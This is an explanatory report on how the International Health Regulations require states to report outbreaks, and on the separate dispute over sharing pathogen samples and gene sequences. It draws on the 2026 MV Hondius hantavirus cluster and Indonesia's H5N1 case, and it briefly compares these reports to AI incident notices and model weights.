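# The duty to report outbreaks and the bargain over pathogen samples, with the parallel for AI incidents

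## Outbreak reports, gene sequences and samples: what each is and which law covers it

A health ministry that finds a cluster of unexplained severe illness can send three things abroad. The first is a report of how many people are ill, how many have died, where they live and what their doctors have seen. The second is the genetic sequence of the virus or bacterium, which a laboratory can read and store as text, so it can be sent by email. The third is a sample, which is physical material containing the pathogen, such as a swab from a patient or a virus grown in a laboratory.

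International law treats outbreak reports, samples and gene sequences differently. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, administers the International Health Regulations (IHR), which are binding rules on disease that may cross borders. Under the IHR, a government must report a dangerous outbreak to WHO and is owed nothing in return. Samples also come under other rules. Many governments claim a right to decide who may use biological material from their territory and to ask for a share of the benefits, which for a pathogen are usually vaccines, drugs or money. Governments and lawyers still disagree about whether gene sequences should be treated like reports or like samples.

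### What a report, a sequence and a sample each allow

A report can be useful before anyone knows what the disease is. David Heymann of WHO gave an example in the Institute of Medicine's *Global Public Health Governance and the Revised International Health Regulations* (2010). On 12 March 2003, WHO learned of an outbreak of an unknown respiratory disease in Hong Kong. It issued a press release because it had no other way to reach every health minister at once. Two days later, Canada and Singapore reported a similar disease in people who had recently travelled to Hong Kong. On 15 March, Singapore's health ministry told WHO that a doctor who had treated patients in Singapore was on a plane to Frankfurt, and WHO helped arrange the doctor's care there. The same day, WHO issued a second release that named the disease severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), alerted travellers and health workers,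 and gave a case definition, the criteria clinicians use to decide whether a patient counts as a case.

A hospital on another continent can use a case definition to recognise and isolate a patient. Border officials can use place names to decide which travellers to ask about symptoms, and epidemiologists can use counts over time to estimate how fast the disease is spreading. Reports of animal disease work in a similar way. When Sudan reported an outbreak of Rift Valley fever in October 2008, the worry was that infected livestock would cross the Red Sea to Yemen and Saudi Arabia and be slaughtered there in religious ceremonies. By then every country had an office on call day and night for such messages, and WHO could warn all the health ministries directly.

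A gene sequence contains enough information to build a test, unlike an outbreak report. A genetic test looks for a stretch of code that the pathogen has and other organisms lack, so a laboratory that has never handled the pathogen can design one from the sequence. Some vaccines carry instructions for making a single protein of the virus, and their designers need only the code for that protein. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* (Hampton, 2023) cites COVID-19 as the clearest case. Researchers posted the virus's genome in the online databases GISAID and GenBank, and others began developing countermeasures before they could isolate the virus or obtain a sample.

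A laboratory generally needs the virus itself to test whether a drug stops it from growing, or whether the antibodies of vaccinated people still recognise it. Hampton expects sequence information to replace physical organisms in much research and development, but grants that samples still matter for testing many vaccines and antiviral drugs.

Samples also travel slowly. *A Global Collaborative Comparison of SARS-CoV-2 Antigenicity Across 15 Laboratories* (2024) compared how antibodies react to variants of the COVID-19 virus, which required laboratories to ship virus isolates (virus grown from patient material) to one another. Some laboratories received their material late, and some could not quickly grow enough of it. The researchers classed these as logistical problems, so at least part of the delay in sharing samples would remain even if no government asked for anything in return. They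 suggested that laboratories grow their own isolates where feasible, which is sensible once a virus has spread everywhere. But at the start of an outbreak, the country with the first patients may hold the only samples, and that is when samples are worth most, both to vaccine developers and as something to bargain with.

### Two bodies of law with different purposes

The International Health Regulations (IHR) bind 196 states, WHO's 194 members and two others, according to WHO's overview, *International Health Regulations*. Article 2 of the current text, circulated in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sets their purpose as preventing, controlling and responding to the international spread of disease while avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". Article 6 requires states to report within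 24 hours of assessing an event and provides no payment for reporting. A reporting state may tell WHO what support it needs, and WHO must collaborate in the response if the state asks. WHO's Director-General can also declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, drugs and other health products once a PHEIC has been declared. That help is based on "public health risks and needs", so a country that reported promptly has no stronger claim to it than a neighbour with the same needs that reported nothing.

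In the years before 1992, companies from industrialised countries collected biological material in developing countries rich in plants and animals, turned it into profitable products and shared none of the gain with the local population. Critics called this biopiracy, and the Convention on Biological Diversity was partly a response to it. The treaty has three objectives: conserving biological diversity, using it sustainably, and sharing fairly the benefits that come from genetic resources (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011). Under the same text, authority to determine access to those resources "rests with the national governments". A supplementary treaty, the *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (2010), sets out the third objective in more detail. The two treaties are the basis of access and benefit-sharing (ABS), under which a country may require its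 permission (prior informed consent) and a contract (mutually agreed terms) before anyone uses its genetic resources.

The Convention on Biological Diversity defines genetic material as any material "of plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains functional units of heredity. This is broad enough to include viruses, though the drafters were not thinking chiefly of them. Indonesia relied on this body of law when it stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1 avian influenza toward the end of 2006. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, thought this went against the convention's purpose, which was to protect resources that people had invested in and cultivated, whereas the flu virus had invaded Indonesia and the aim was to contain and finally eradicate it. He added that the convention's member states had discussed avian influenza as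 a threat to wildlife.

The opposing argument is that pathogens fit the treaty's wording. *The Nagoya Protocol on access and benefit sharing* (2023), an article on animal health, holds that they "certainly meet the formal definition" of a genetic resource. Fidler seems to have the stronger argument about why the treaty exists, but according to Hampton, access and benefit sharing has become the favoured policy for sharing pathogens. The negotiators of the Nagoya Protocol did see a difficulty with health emergencies, and in Article 8(b) they told governments to "pay due regard" to them when writing national rules (the text is reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Nagoya Protocol on Access and Benefit-sharing*). The animal health article notes that governments "may" then consider the need for fast access and fast sharing of benefits, but they don't have to.

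The word "material" is hard to apply to sequence information, because a file is not obviously a material. Hampton reports a broad understanding that sequences therefore fall outside both treaties, but *Navigating the policy landscape* (2026), a review of national ABS rules for pathogens, still describes the protocol's application to sequences as contested.

The biodiversity convention also provides for emergency warnings. Under Article 14, states are to promote notification and exchange of information, "on the basis of reciprocity", about activities likely to harm biodiversity in other countries. Under the next clause, if the danger is imminent or grave, the state is to immediately notify the countries that may be affected. Although the treaty is built around exchange, it does not make this urgent warning conditional on reciprocity. Both clauses apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate",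 so neither is a strict duty.

### Unconditional duties and legal separation

The duty to report under the IHR is unconditional, meaning that a state owes it whether or not anyone gives anything in return. A state can still be worse off for reporting. Under the 1969 IHR, a country that reported yellow fever could expect others to demand vaccination certificates from its travellers until the outbreak was over. An outbreak that frightens people more than yellow fever does can do far more harm, because the country can lose trade and tourism.

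The people who revised the rules knew this. Heymann recalled that one goal of the revision was to change the norm so that other governments would still expect a country to report but would also respect it for doing so. Respect, help on request and a rule against needless trade restrictions may all make reporting less damaging for a country, but it cannot make its report conditional on receiving them.

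Legal separation means that failure to agree on benefits neither suspends nor delays the duty to warn. Suppose a government and a vaccine company are quarrelling over who gets the first doses when a hospital finds a new cluster of cases. The government must still report the cluster to WHO within the usual time limit. The separation applies in only one direction, so a warning may still lead to help, and richer countries may still have good reason to share vaccines.

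Treating reports and samples separately also leaves open whether countries should share samples without conditions. In 2007 the United States delegation to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting at which WHO's member states take decisions, maintained that countries must share both data and virus samples "on a timely basis and without preconditions". That goes well beyond a duty to report, because a ministry could be obliged to report every outbreak and still be allowed to set terms for sharing samples.

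A treaty can separate the duty to report outbreaks from the bargain over samples, but whether that keeps warnings fast depends on how governments behave. A government that feels cheated over vaccines might delay its next report even if the law requires a prompt one, and a government with no grievance might stay silent to protect tourism.

When an AI system has caused serious harm, or nearly has, its developer can send the authorities an incident notice, which is a first report of what happened. Investigators may then want logs of what the system did, transcripts, access to the model, or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The notice resembles an outbreak report fairly closely. The weights are harder to classify. They can be sent as a file, like a gene sequence, but anyone with a copy can run the model, much as a laboratory with a sample can grow the virus.

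### Chronology, 1992 to November 2026

- 22 May 1992: Governments adopt the agreed text of the Convention on Biological Diversity in Nairobi. It enters into force on 29 December 1993.
- May 2005: The World Health Assembly adopts the revised IHR, which become binding on 15 June 2007.
- Late 2006: Indonesia stops sharing H5N1 samples with WHO after an Australian company develops a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had supplied.
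- 29 October 2010: States conclude the Nagoya Protocol. It enters into force on 12 October 2014.
- 2011: WHO's member states adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which ties the sharing of potentially pandemic flu viruses to the sharing of benefits. The date comes from *Discussing the Drawbacks of the Implementation of Access and Benefit Sharing* (2021).
- 1 June 2024: The World Health Assembly amends the IHR. The changes take effect on 19 September 2025 for most states, and the amended text as of that date applies to 182 of the 196.
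- 20 May 2025: The World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as the first of its kind. Member states put off the hardest part, an annex that is to set up a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system.
- 13 November 2026: The ninth round of talks on the PABS annex ends in Geneva without a finished text. In WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) governments renew their aim of having it ready for the Assembly of May 2027, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more sessions, in January, February and March.

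## How the International Health Regulations make countries report outbreaks

The IHR set out a chain of reports that begins with a doctor or a local clinic and ends with WHO informing other governments. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) contains the main steps, and the 2024 amendments kept nearly all of them. A 2026 hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship is a useful example of this chain because WHO published the dates on which the first patients fell ill, saw a doctor or died.

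The Dutch-flagged MV Hondius left Ushuaia in Argentina on 1 April 2026. According to WHO (2026), a man on board developed a fever on 6 April and died on 11 April, and nobody tested him for an infection. A woman who had been in close contact with him went ashore at Saint Helena, a British territory, on 24 April. Her condition worsened on a flight to Johannesburg the next day, and she died on 26 April. A second man saw the ship's doctor on 24 April with signs of pneumonia. Three days later he was flown from Ascension Island, also British, to intensive care in South Africa. On 2 May another woman with pneumonia died, and a South African laboratory found that the man in intensive care had hantavirus, which people usually catch from infected rodents. The United Kingdom notified WHO the same day.

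### From the first patient to the national government

Annex 1 of the IHR lists what each level of a country's health system must be able to do. Local services must detect disease or death above the level expected for the time and place, and report it immediately. Regional authorities must confirm and assess those reports, and pass urgent ones to the national level. An event is urgent if it seriously affects public health, or if it is unusual or unexpected and could easily spread. The national authorities must be able to assess every urgent report within 48 hours. Article 6 then gives the state 24 hours from the assessment to notify WHO.

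A ministry therefore has up to three days after receiving an urgent report to notify the WHO. The earlier stages of reporting must happen "immediately", but have no limit in hours. The 24 hours do not start when the first patient falls ill or when a hospital becomes worried.

The 48-hour limit is also weaker than it looks, because Annex 1 lists it as a capacity that states must develop, and Article 6 does not set it as a deadline for each event. India, New Zealand and the United States proposed that Article 6 require assessment within 48 hours of the relevant information reaching the national contact point, and Russia and Malaysia proposed something similar (WHO, 2023). The text adopted in 2024 keeps the limit in Annex 1. It is still easier to show that a government delayed reporting a finished assessment than that it took too long to make one.

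Article 5 also gave each state five years to build these capacities, starting when the IHR took effect for that state. A state could get a two-year extension and, in exceptional circumstances, up to two more years.

A ship has no district health office, so Article 28 requires its captain to tell the next port, as early as possible before arrival, about any illness that suggests an infectious disease. The port must pass this on to the health authority at once. Information about the Hondius patients was scattered among the ship, two islands and a hospital in Johannesburg, and the cases did not look like an outbreak until somebody put it together.

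### The four questions in Annex 2

Annex 2 contains a flowchart that WHO calls the decision instrument. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. It must always work through four questions for a second group of diseases, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. It must do the same for any other event that might be of international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The events don't have to be infectious. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* also lists contaminated food, natural disasters, and chemical and radiological incidents.

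The 2024 amendments made one addition to the flowchart, which now expressly mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). Governments could already notify such clusters under the old wording, but it is now harder to argue that officials may wait for a diagnosis before they start on the flowchart's questions.

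PAHO, the Pan American Health Organization, which is WHO's regional office for the Americas, words the questions as follows:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. If fewer than two are yes, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* gives the outcome as "Not notified at this stage" and instructs the state to reassess when more information arrives. A government that decides in good faith not to notify may therefore have to do so days later.

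The words "serious" and "significant" leave a lot to judgement. WHO's *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument*, which are not binding, suggest asking whether the number of cases or deaths is large for the place, time or population. Two deaths from pneumonia would be a large number on a small ship but not in a city hospital in winter. The threshold is also low by design. Article 6 covers events that "may" constitute a PHEIC, so states have to notify WHO of many events that turn out not to be one.

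Here is how the questions come out on three dates in the hantavirus outbreak, for someone who had all the information that existed on each date:

| Question | 11 April: first death | 26 April: second death | 2 May: notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Unclear: one death, no tests | Probably yes: two deaths and a third patient getting worse | Yes: three deaths and a patient in intensive care |
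| Unusual or unexpected? | Unclear: cause unknown | Probably yes: the woman had been in close contact with the first man | Yes: a rare infection, on a ship |
| Risk of international spread? | Possible: passengers from many countries | Yes: a sick passenger had taken an international flight | Yes |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Little sign of it | Possible | Likely |

On this reading, the event qualified by 26 April, six days before the notification, though it is unclear whether anyone could have recognized this at the time. The woman's first symptoms were gastrointestinal, and no laboratory had yet connected her illness with the first man's. The man in intensive care had tested negative for many respiratory pathogens before the hantavirus result came back. But the questions can be answered without a diagnosis, and two linked deaths plus an unexplained pneumonia would have been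 enough for the event to qualify.

WHO's reports on the outbreak do not give the times at which British officials received the information or finished assessing it, so they do not show whether the United Kingdom met its 24-hour deadline, though it may well have. If its officials learned of the cluster on 1 or 2 May, no government missed the notification deadline, even though WHO heard 21 days after the first death.

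### Notification and the reports that follow

Each state notifies WHO through its National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour. The 2024 amendments also require each state to have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the rules. In a large country, one office may not be able to do both jobs well.

Article 6 requires a state to report events that occur in its territory. This rule is easier to apply to an outbreak in a hospital or a province than to one on a ship. The Hondius flew the Dutch flag, its passengers had gone ashore or left by air at two British islands, and two of the patients had reached South Africa. Article 9 partly covers such cases. It requires a state to tell WHO within 24 hours, "as far as practicable", when it has evidence of a health risk outside its territory, shown by imported or exported cases. More than one government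 may therefore have had something to report, and the British government reported first.

A first notification may contain little detail. In this outbreak, it described a cluster of severe respiratory illness with two deaths and one critically ill passenger. Article 6.2 then requires the state to keep sending WHO timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed public health information, including, where possible, case definitions, laboratory results, the source and type of the risk, case and death numbers, and the measures it has taken. Governments disagree about whether "public health information" includes gene sequences or samples, but it clearly includes case counts, which changed quickly in this outbreak. WHO's count rose from seven cases on 4 May to eight on 8 May, when WHO (2026) reported that all six laboratory-confirmed infections were Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between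 people. By 13 May the count was 11, according to WHO (2026), including a French passenger who fell ill on the way home.

Focal Points also used these channels to talk to each other. Argentina's Focal Point sent passenger and crew lists, sorted by nationality, to the countries concerned. The Dutch Focal Point and the ship's operator together informed 12 countries whose nationals had left the ship at Saint Helena, according to WHO's *Public health in action*.

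### When a government is unsure or says nothing

Officials may not have enough information to answer the four questions. In that case, a state can consult WHO under Article 8, sharing what it knows without formally notifying. In the 2005 text, a state "may" do this. The 2024 text changes the word to "should" and adds "in a timely manner", so consultation is more strongly expected but still not required. Consultation makes sense for an event like the first death on the Hondius, with no tests and no other known patients.

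Under Article 9, WHO may use reports from sources other than the government concerned, such as journalists, doctors or other governments. It must assess these reports, pass them to the state where the event is said to be happening, and try to get verification before acting. Article 10 gives that state 24 hours to send at least an initial reply and any public health information it has about the event. WHO must offer to help assess the danger. If the state declines the offer and the risk is large enough, WHO could share its information with other states under the 2005 text and "should" do so under the 2024 text.

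Verification is probably the part of the IHR that does most to discourage silence. A government that hides an outbreak can no longer assume that WHO won't find out, and an official who must answer a specific question within a day has less room to stay silent than one who decides alone whether to report. But the state can reply with a very short acknowledgement, and WHO cannot enter a country to check. Verification produces information only if the state has it and is willing to share it.

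### What WHO may pass on

Article 11 tries to protect the reporting country without keeping others in the dark. WHO must send other governments, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a risk. For information that a state has supplied through notification or consultation, WHO may not make it generally available to other states until one of several conditions holds, unless the state agrees. The conditions are that:

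- the Director-General has declared a PHEIC;
- WHO has confirmed that the disease has spread internationally;
- control measures are unlikely to work, or the state lacks the capacity to carry them out;
- the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate international measures.

WHO must consult the state first, but the state has no veto. If other information about the event is already public, WHO may also publish its own account.

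The restriction does not cover reports that WHO receives from unofficial sources under Article 9. A government therefore has some control over how its information is shared if it notifies WHO early, but not if it waits for a journalist to find the outbreak. This is one of the few rewards for promptness in the IHR, though it is small and lasts only until the disease crosses a border.

The restriction hardly mattered in the hantavirus outbreak because a sick passenger had already flown to another continent. According to allAfrica's *WHO Leads Response to Cruise Ship Hantavirus Outbreak*, WHO informed Focal Points around the world before it published anything. Its first public report appeared on 4 May, two days after the notification.

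Declaring a PHEIC is a separate step. Under Article 12, the Director-General consults the affected state. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General decides after hearing from an Emergency Committee of experts. Since 2024 the Director-General must also decide whether a PHEIC is a "pandemic emergency", meaning a communicable disease that has spread widely or probably will, exceeds or threatens to exceed the capacity of health systems, causes or threatens substantial social or economic disruption, and needs rapid and equitable international action. WHO rated the global risk from the Hondius as low.

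### What a reporting country gets

A notification earns no payment, but it can lead to several kinds of help, which differ a good deal in what they are worth.

The most dependable is practical assistance from WHO. Under Article 13 a state can ask for technical guidance, an assessment of whether control measures are working, and teams of experts if necessary. In May 2026 WHO supplied items for collecting samples and helped ship the samples to the Institut Pasteur in Dakar. allAfrica's *Hantavirus Outbreak On Cruise Ship Not 'Another Covid', WHO Says* reported that a WHO expert boarded the ship in Cabo Verde with Dutch doctors. WHO also arranged repatriation flights with the European Union and distributed testing materials that Chile and Argentina had provided. By 2 July, when WHO (2026) published its closing report, there had been 13 cases and three deaths, all among people who had travelled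 on the ship. Health authorities in 33 countries and territories had followed up contacts.

The United Kingdom received little of this help for notifying WHO. Most of it went to where the patients and the ship were. That is the right way to run an emergency, but it makes help from WHO a weak incentive to report for a country that can manage on its own. For a poor country with an outbreak it cannot control, that help may be the best reason to report.

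Article 43 is meant to address a government's fear that reporting an outbreak will lose it trade or tourism. Other states may go beyond WHO's recommendations, but their measures must not restrict traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would give the same protection. The measures must be based on scientific principles and the available evidence, including advice from WHO. A state that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must generally give WHO its reasons within 48 hours of imposing the measure and review it within three months. The affected country can request consultations, which since 2024 may go through the Director-General. WHO can ask the state that imposed the measure to reconsider it.

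WHO can ask a government to reconsider a restriction, but Article 43 gives it no power to lift one and provides no compensation for exporters or hotel owners who lose a season's income. The damage is usually done before a government withdraws an unjustified ban, and the three-month review is far too slow for perishable goods or holiday bookings.

The Hondius is a mild example. On 4 May WHO advised against any travel or trade restrictions, but by 7 May Cabo Verde had declined to let the ship dock, citing public health concerns. Spain accepted it in the Canary Islands. Article 28 says that a state shall not prevent a ship from calling at a port for public health reasons, but it also lets a state send the ship on to the nearest suitable port if its own is not equipped to apply health measures, so Cabo Verde may have been within its rights. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus,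 thanked Spain for its "solidarity" and "moral duty", as though accepting the ship were a favour rather than a legal obligation.

This also limits what the outbreak can show about incentives. The United Kingdom had little to lose by reporting it, since the ship was Dutch, the voyage had begun in Argentina and no British tourist resort was at risk. A government faces a much harder choice when the outbreak is in its own capital.

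The 2024 amendments added two further benefits, both of which developing countries had wanted in some form. The first is WHO's duty to remove barriers to health products during a PHEIC. WHO must assess needs and supplies, use or set up channels for allocating products, and support countries that ask for help in expanding production. If a manufacturer agrees, WHO must also share the technical file on its product within 30 days of a state's request, so that the state's regulator can evaluate the product. Other governments undertake to cooperate, "subject to applicable law and available resources". That qualifier matters because vaccines belong to manufacturers and the governments that bought them, not to WHO.

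Most notified events also never become a PHEIC, and the new duty has no effect on those. To expect any benefit from it, a health minister deciding whether to notify an unexplained cluster of cases would have to guess that the cluster will become an international emergency, that a vaccine will exist, and that richer countries will share some of it.

The second addition, Article 44 bis, creates a Coordinating Financial Mechanism. It is meant to analyse what countries need, identify money already available, help countries apply for it, and encourage voluntary contributions. The article does not oblige any state to pay into the mechanism. If the money comes, it would be useful for laboratories and staff who can notice outbreaks sooner. The case of the last hantavirus patient shows why these are worth funding. The patient was on Tristan da Cunha, an island with little diagnostic equipment, so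 the infection could not be confirmed until a sample reached the United Kingdom.

### No penalty for failing to report

The IHR contain no penalty for a state that breaks its duty to report. If states disagree about whether one of them has complied, Article 56 requires them to negotiate. They may agree to refer the dispute to the Director-General, and they may go to arbitration only if they have accepted it. A dispute between a state and WHO goes to the World Health Assembly, where that state may well have a vote.

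The 2024 amendments added a committee of all the states to support implementation. It must meet at least every two years and can discuss problems and share good practice. Its founding article describes it as "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and requires it to work in a "non-punitive" way, so the governments that negotiated it clearly did not want it to act as a court.

States that impose needless restrictions also go unpunished. A government deciding whether to report an outbreak therefore has to consider that nobody can enforce either its own duty to report or other states' promise to avoid needless restrictions. The remaining pressure to report comes from the risk of exposure, because WHO can seek verification and tell other states what it has learned, and those states may trust the country's reports less in future. A later section covers how often states still report late.

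### Which states follow which version

Each WHO member state can reject an amendment to the IHR. Under the 2005 text, states had 18 months from the Director-General's formal notice to do so, and the amendment took effect after 24 months for those that had not rejected it. Amendments adopted in 2022, which took effect on 31 May 2024, shortened these periods to 10 and 12 months.

The Director-General gave notice of the 2024 amendments on 19 September 2024. According to a British government answer published by UK Parliament, states that had accepted the shorter periods in the 2022 amendments had until 19 July 2025 to reject the new ones or enter a reservation. The 2024 amendments took effect for those states on 19 September 2025. The United Kingdom accepted all of them, so the new text applied when it reported the Hondius. States that had stayed outside the 2022 amendments kept the old timetable.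 They had until March 2026 to reject the 2024 amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2026 for those that did not.

On 19 September 2025 the amended text did not apply to 14 states, some of which had not refused it but were still on the slower timetable. The United States officially rejected it on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline for doing so, according to a Reuters report summarised in ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules* (2025). Two years earlier, US negotiators had been among those asking for a firmer deadline in Article 6.

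Under Article 61, an amendment does not take effect for a state that rejects it, and the older rules continue to apply. The rejection by itself therefore did not release the United States from reporting. Both versions contain the same four questions, require a notification when two answers are yes, and set a 24-hour limit. The older text permits but does not require consultation in uncertain cases, does not name unexplained respiratory clusters, and has neither the provisions on health products nor the financial mechanism. A state can withdraw its rejection at any time by writing to the Director-General.

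## Whether the duty to report also covers samples and gene sequences

Under Article 6.2 of the IHR, a state that has notified an outbreak must keep sending WHO "public health information" about it, but the IHR does not define that phrase. Everyone agrees that it includes the number of deaths. If it also includes samples, a government that withholds a virus until somebody promises it vaccines is breaking the same rule as one that hides an outbreak. Otherwise, the government may bargain over the virus for as long as it likes, provided it keeps reporting.

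Indonesia brought this question to public attention when it withheld H5N1 samples from WHO. About a year later, Fidler described a wide reading of "public health information" that includes samples and a narrow one that does not, without choosing between them.

### The wide reading

Critics of Indonesia had to rely on the IHR because no other international law clearly required the country to share the virus. Influenza laboratories had exchanged samples for decades through WHO's Global Influenza Surveillance Network, but no treaty governed the network, and the 1969 version of the IHR did not cover influenza. A long-standing practice can become binding custom if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Fidler doubted that states shared samples for that reason, since the network had run with hardly any reference to law.

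The main argument for the wide reading starts from the purpose of the IHR, which is to control the international spread of disease. Lawyers interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its purpose. Controlling influenza requires the virus itself, because laboratories use it to track how a strain is changing and to keep diagnostic tests accurate. A state that reports human cases of H5N1 but keeps the virus has given WHO only part of what it needs to judge the danger. On this view, it would be absurd for the IHR to require the report but not the sample.

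If this argument were right, states would also have to admit WHO's investigators and hand over spare vaccines, since both would make disease easier to control, but the IHR require neither. A treaty's purpose helps a reader choose among a word's natural meanings, but it can't add a duty that the negotiators left out. Requiring a report without a sample isn't absurd either, because the SARS alert of March 2003 was useful before anyone knew the cause.

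The wide reading covers samples for risk assessment, which means working out what the virus is and how dangerous it is, but not for risk management, which includes making vaccines. Under this reading, a state would send its virus for surveillance without conditions but could still negotiate over any vaccine that came from it. Supporters say this makes the duty compatible with biodiversity law.

A laboratory can use the same vial for both surveillance and vaccine development, as Indonesia had learned from the Australian vaccine. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of viruses from the network without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Unless a contract limits what recipients may do with a virus, a country that sends it for surveillance is in practice also supplying it for vaccine development.

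Supporters of the wide reading also cite resolution WHA59.2, *Application of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 26 May 2006. In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern about H5N1, which persisted in poultry in parts of Asia and elsewhere and was still causing sporadic severe disease in people. It asked states to begin following the relevant parts of the new IHR at once, a year before they became binding. It also urged them to send WHO's collaborating centres "information and relevant biological materials" on dangerous avian influenza and other new strains. Supporters take this as guidance from WHO's highest body on what the duty to share information includes.

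The resolution is weak guidance, however, because the Assembly asked for early compliance "on a voluntary basis" and its resolutions do not have the force of international law. The paragraph on biological materials concerns influenza only, so it couldn't easily establish a duty to share a coronavirus or a hantavirus. The wording also counts against reading "information" to include samples, since the Assembly would then have had no need to add "and relevant biological materials". The resolution does show that governments wanted samples to move quickly and already had vaccines in mind. CIDRAP's *WHO invokes flu rules a year early* reported that they asked WHO's Director-General to look for solutions to the shortage of flu vaccines and unequal access to them.

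Two statements at the World Health Assembly of May 2007 most directly support the view that the duty covers samples. The US delegation, which wanted samples shared without preconditions, said that withholding influenza viruses from the network "will violate the legal obligations we have all agreed to undertake". Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, told the Assembly that countries which did not share avian influenza virus "would fail the IHR".

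These statements matter politically, but neither settles what the treaty means. The United States and Indonesia were both parties to it, and they disagreed. Chan, as Director-General, could not decide the meaning of the text for every state by speaking at a meeting, and she also led the organisation that wanted the samples back.

Timing was also a problem, since the IHR were still a few weeks from becoming binding. A state that has consented to a treaty must not defeat its purpose before it takes effect, and Indonesia had consented by letting the December 2006 deadline for rejection pass. Fidler thought critics could accuse Indonesia of breaching this interim duty. To succeed, they would first have to show that sharing samples is part of the IHR's purpose, which is the point in dispute.

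### The narrow reading

The narrow reading relies on the ordinary meaning of "information", which is knowledge or facts, and a physical sample is neither. A sample does not count as information just because a laboratory can extract information from it. Laboratories can also extract information from patients, and no one supposes that Article 6.2 obliges a state to send its patients to WHO.

The examples in Article 6.2, such as case definitions and laboratory results, fit this meaning, and an official could send all of them by email. The words "where possible including" make the list open-ended, so the absence of samples doesn't prove much on its own. It is more telling because governments knew during the negotiations that some countries had failed to share samples of SARS and H5N1, and they could have added samples to the list.

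Article 46 is the one provision that mentions "biological substances". It requires states to "facilitate the transport, entry, exit, processing and disposal" of these substances and of diagnostic specimens for verification and public health response. This suggests that the negotiators used separate terms for samples and information, but it also shows that they expected samples to cross borders when WHO was checking a report. Two features of the article favour the narrow reading. The duty to facilitate transport requires states to keep customs and permits from getting in the way once somebody has decided to send a sample. It also applies "subject to national law", so a country that legally restricts the export of pathogens can cite that restriction.

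The last piece of evidence comes from the drafting. A working paper of 12 January 2004 contained a clause that would have obliged states to provide "all relevant public health information, materials and samples" in cases of suspected deliberate release of a biological, chemical or radionuclear agent. The negotiators dropped it. Fidler notes that even if they had kept it, it would not have covered a natural outbreak of avian influenza.

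Drafting history is supplementary evidence in treaty law, useful mainly for confirming a meaning or resolving an ambiguity. Governments may also have dropped the 2004 clause because they didn't want the IHR to deal with attacks at all. But Article 7 of the final text is very similar. It requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may be a PHEIC, "irrespective of origin or source", to give WHO "all relevant public health information". The 2004 clause followed that last phrase with "materials and samples". If Article 7 grew out of that clause, as the shared wording suggests, the drafters deliberately removed the samples.

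For samples, the narrow reading is clearly stronger. It gives the words their usual meaning, and the drafting supports it. The wide reading relies on non-binding statements and on a purpose that the text serves by other means. A government may still be wrong to keep a virus that other countries need, but it isn't breaking Article 6.

### How the Assembly left it in 2007

The Assembly did not settle the question in resolution WHA60.28, which it adopted on 23 May 2007. The resolution reaffirmed states' obligations under the IHR but also recognised "the sovereign right of States over their biological resources", so each side could cite part of it. *WHO Moves Closer To Guidelines On Avian Flu Sharing, Access* (Gerhardsen, 2007) reported that governments reached agreement near the end of the meeting, after six days of closed-door talks, and put off the substantive terms and the guidelines on intellectual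 property.

The Assembly asked the Director-General to have a working group draft standard terms for sharing viruses between the countries of origin and WHO's collaborating centres. This request fits badly with an unconditional duty to share, because if those countries already had to hand over their viruses without preconditions, the terms would have much less to cover. But terms would still be needed to govern what the centres do with a virus afterwards, so the request is only weak evidence against the wide reading.

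Fidler thought that neither side wanted a definite legal answer at the time, and that governments had learned from the bargain that withholding samples works. The country that holds the virus has the stronger position whatever the better reading of Article 6, and nobody can compel it to share samples.

Governments eventually wrote separate rules for influenza. The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework of 2011 puts virus sharing and access to vaccines "on an equal footing", according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *72nd session of the World Health Assembly* (2019). That description would be odd if the IHR already required countries to share viruses but left access to vaccines to goodwill.

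### Why sequences are harder

The argument from ordinary meaning, which weighed against including samples, favours including sequences. A sequence is the order of the chemical units in a virus's genome, a fact about the virus that a government can send in a text file. Article 6.2 lists "laboratory results", and a sequence is a laboratory result.

A sequence can partly replace a sample. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development* reported that a WHO paper on influenza found "already several examples" of vaccines, diagnostics or other products made from sequence data alone, though testing them still required samples. A country that must publish the sequence at once and may bargain only over the sample keeps the less valuable part. This is an argument about consequences, and a sequence is still information even when it is valuable. But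 the argument does explain why a government that accepted "laboratory results" in 2005, thinking of a positive or negative test, might object to being told in 2026 that it had agreed to give up the starting material for a vaccine.

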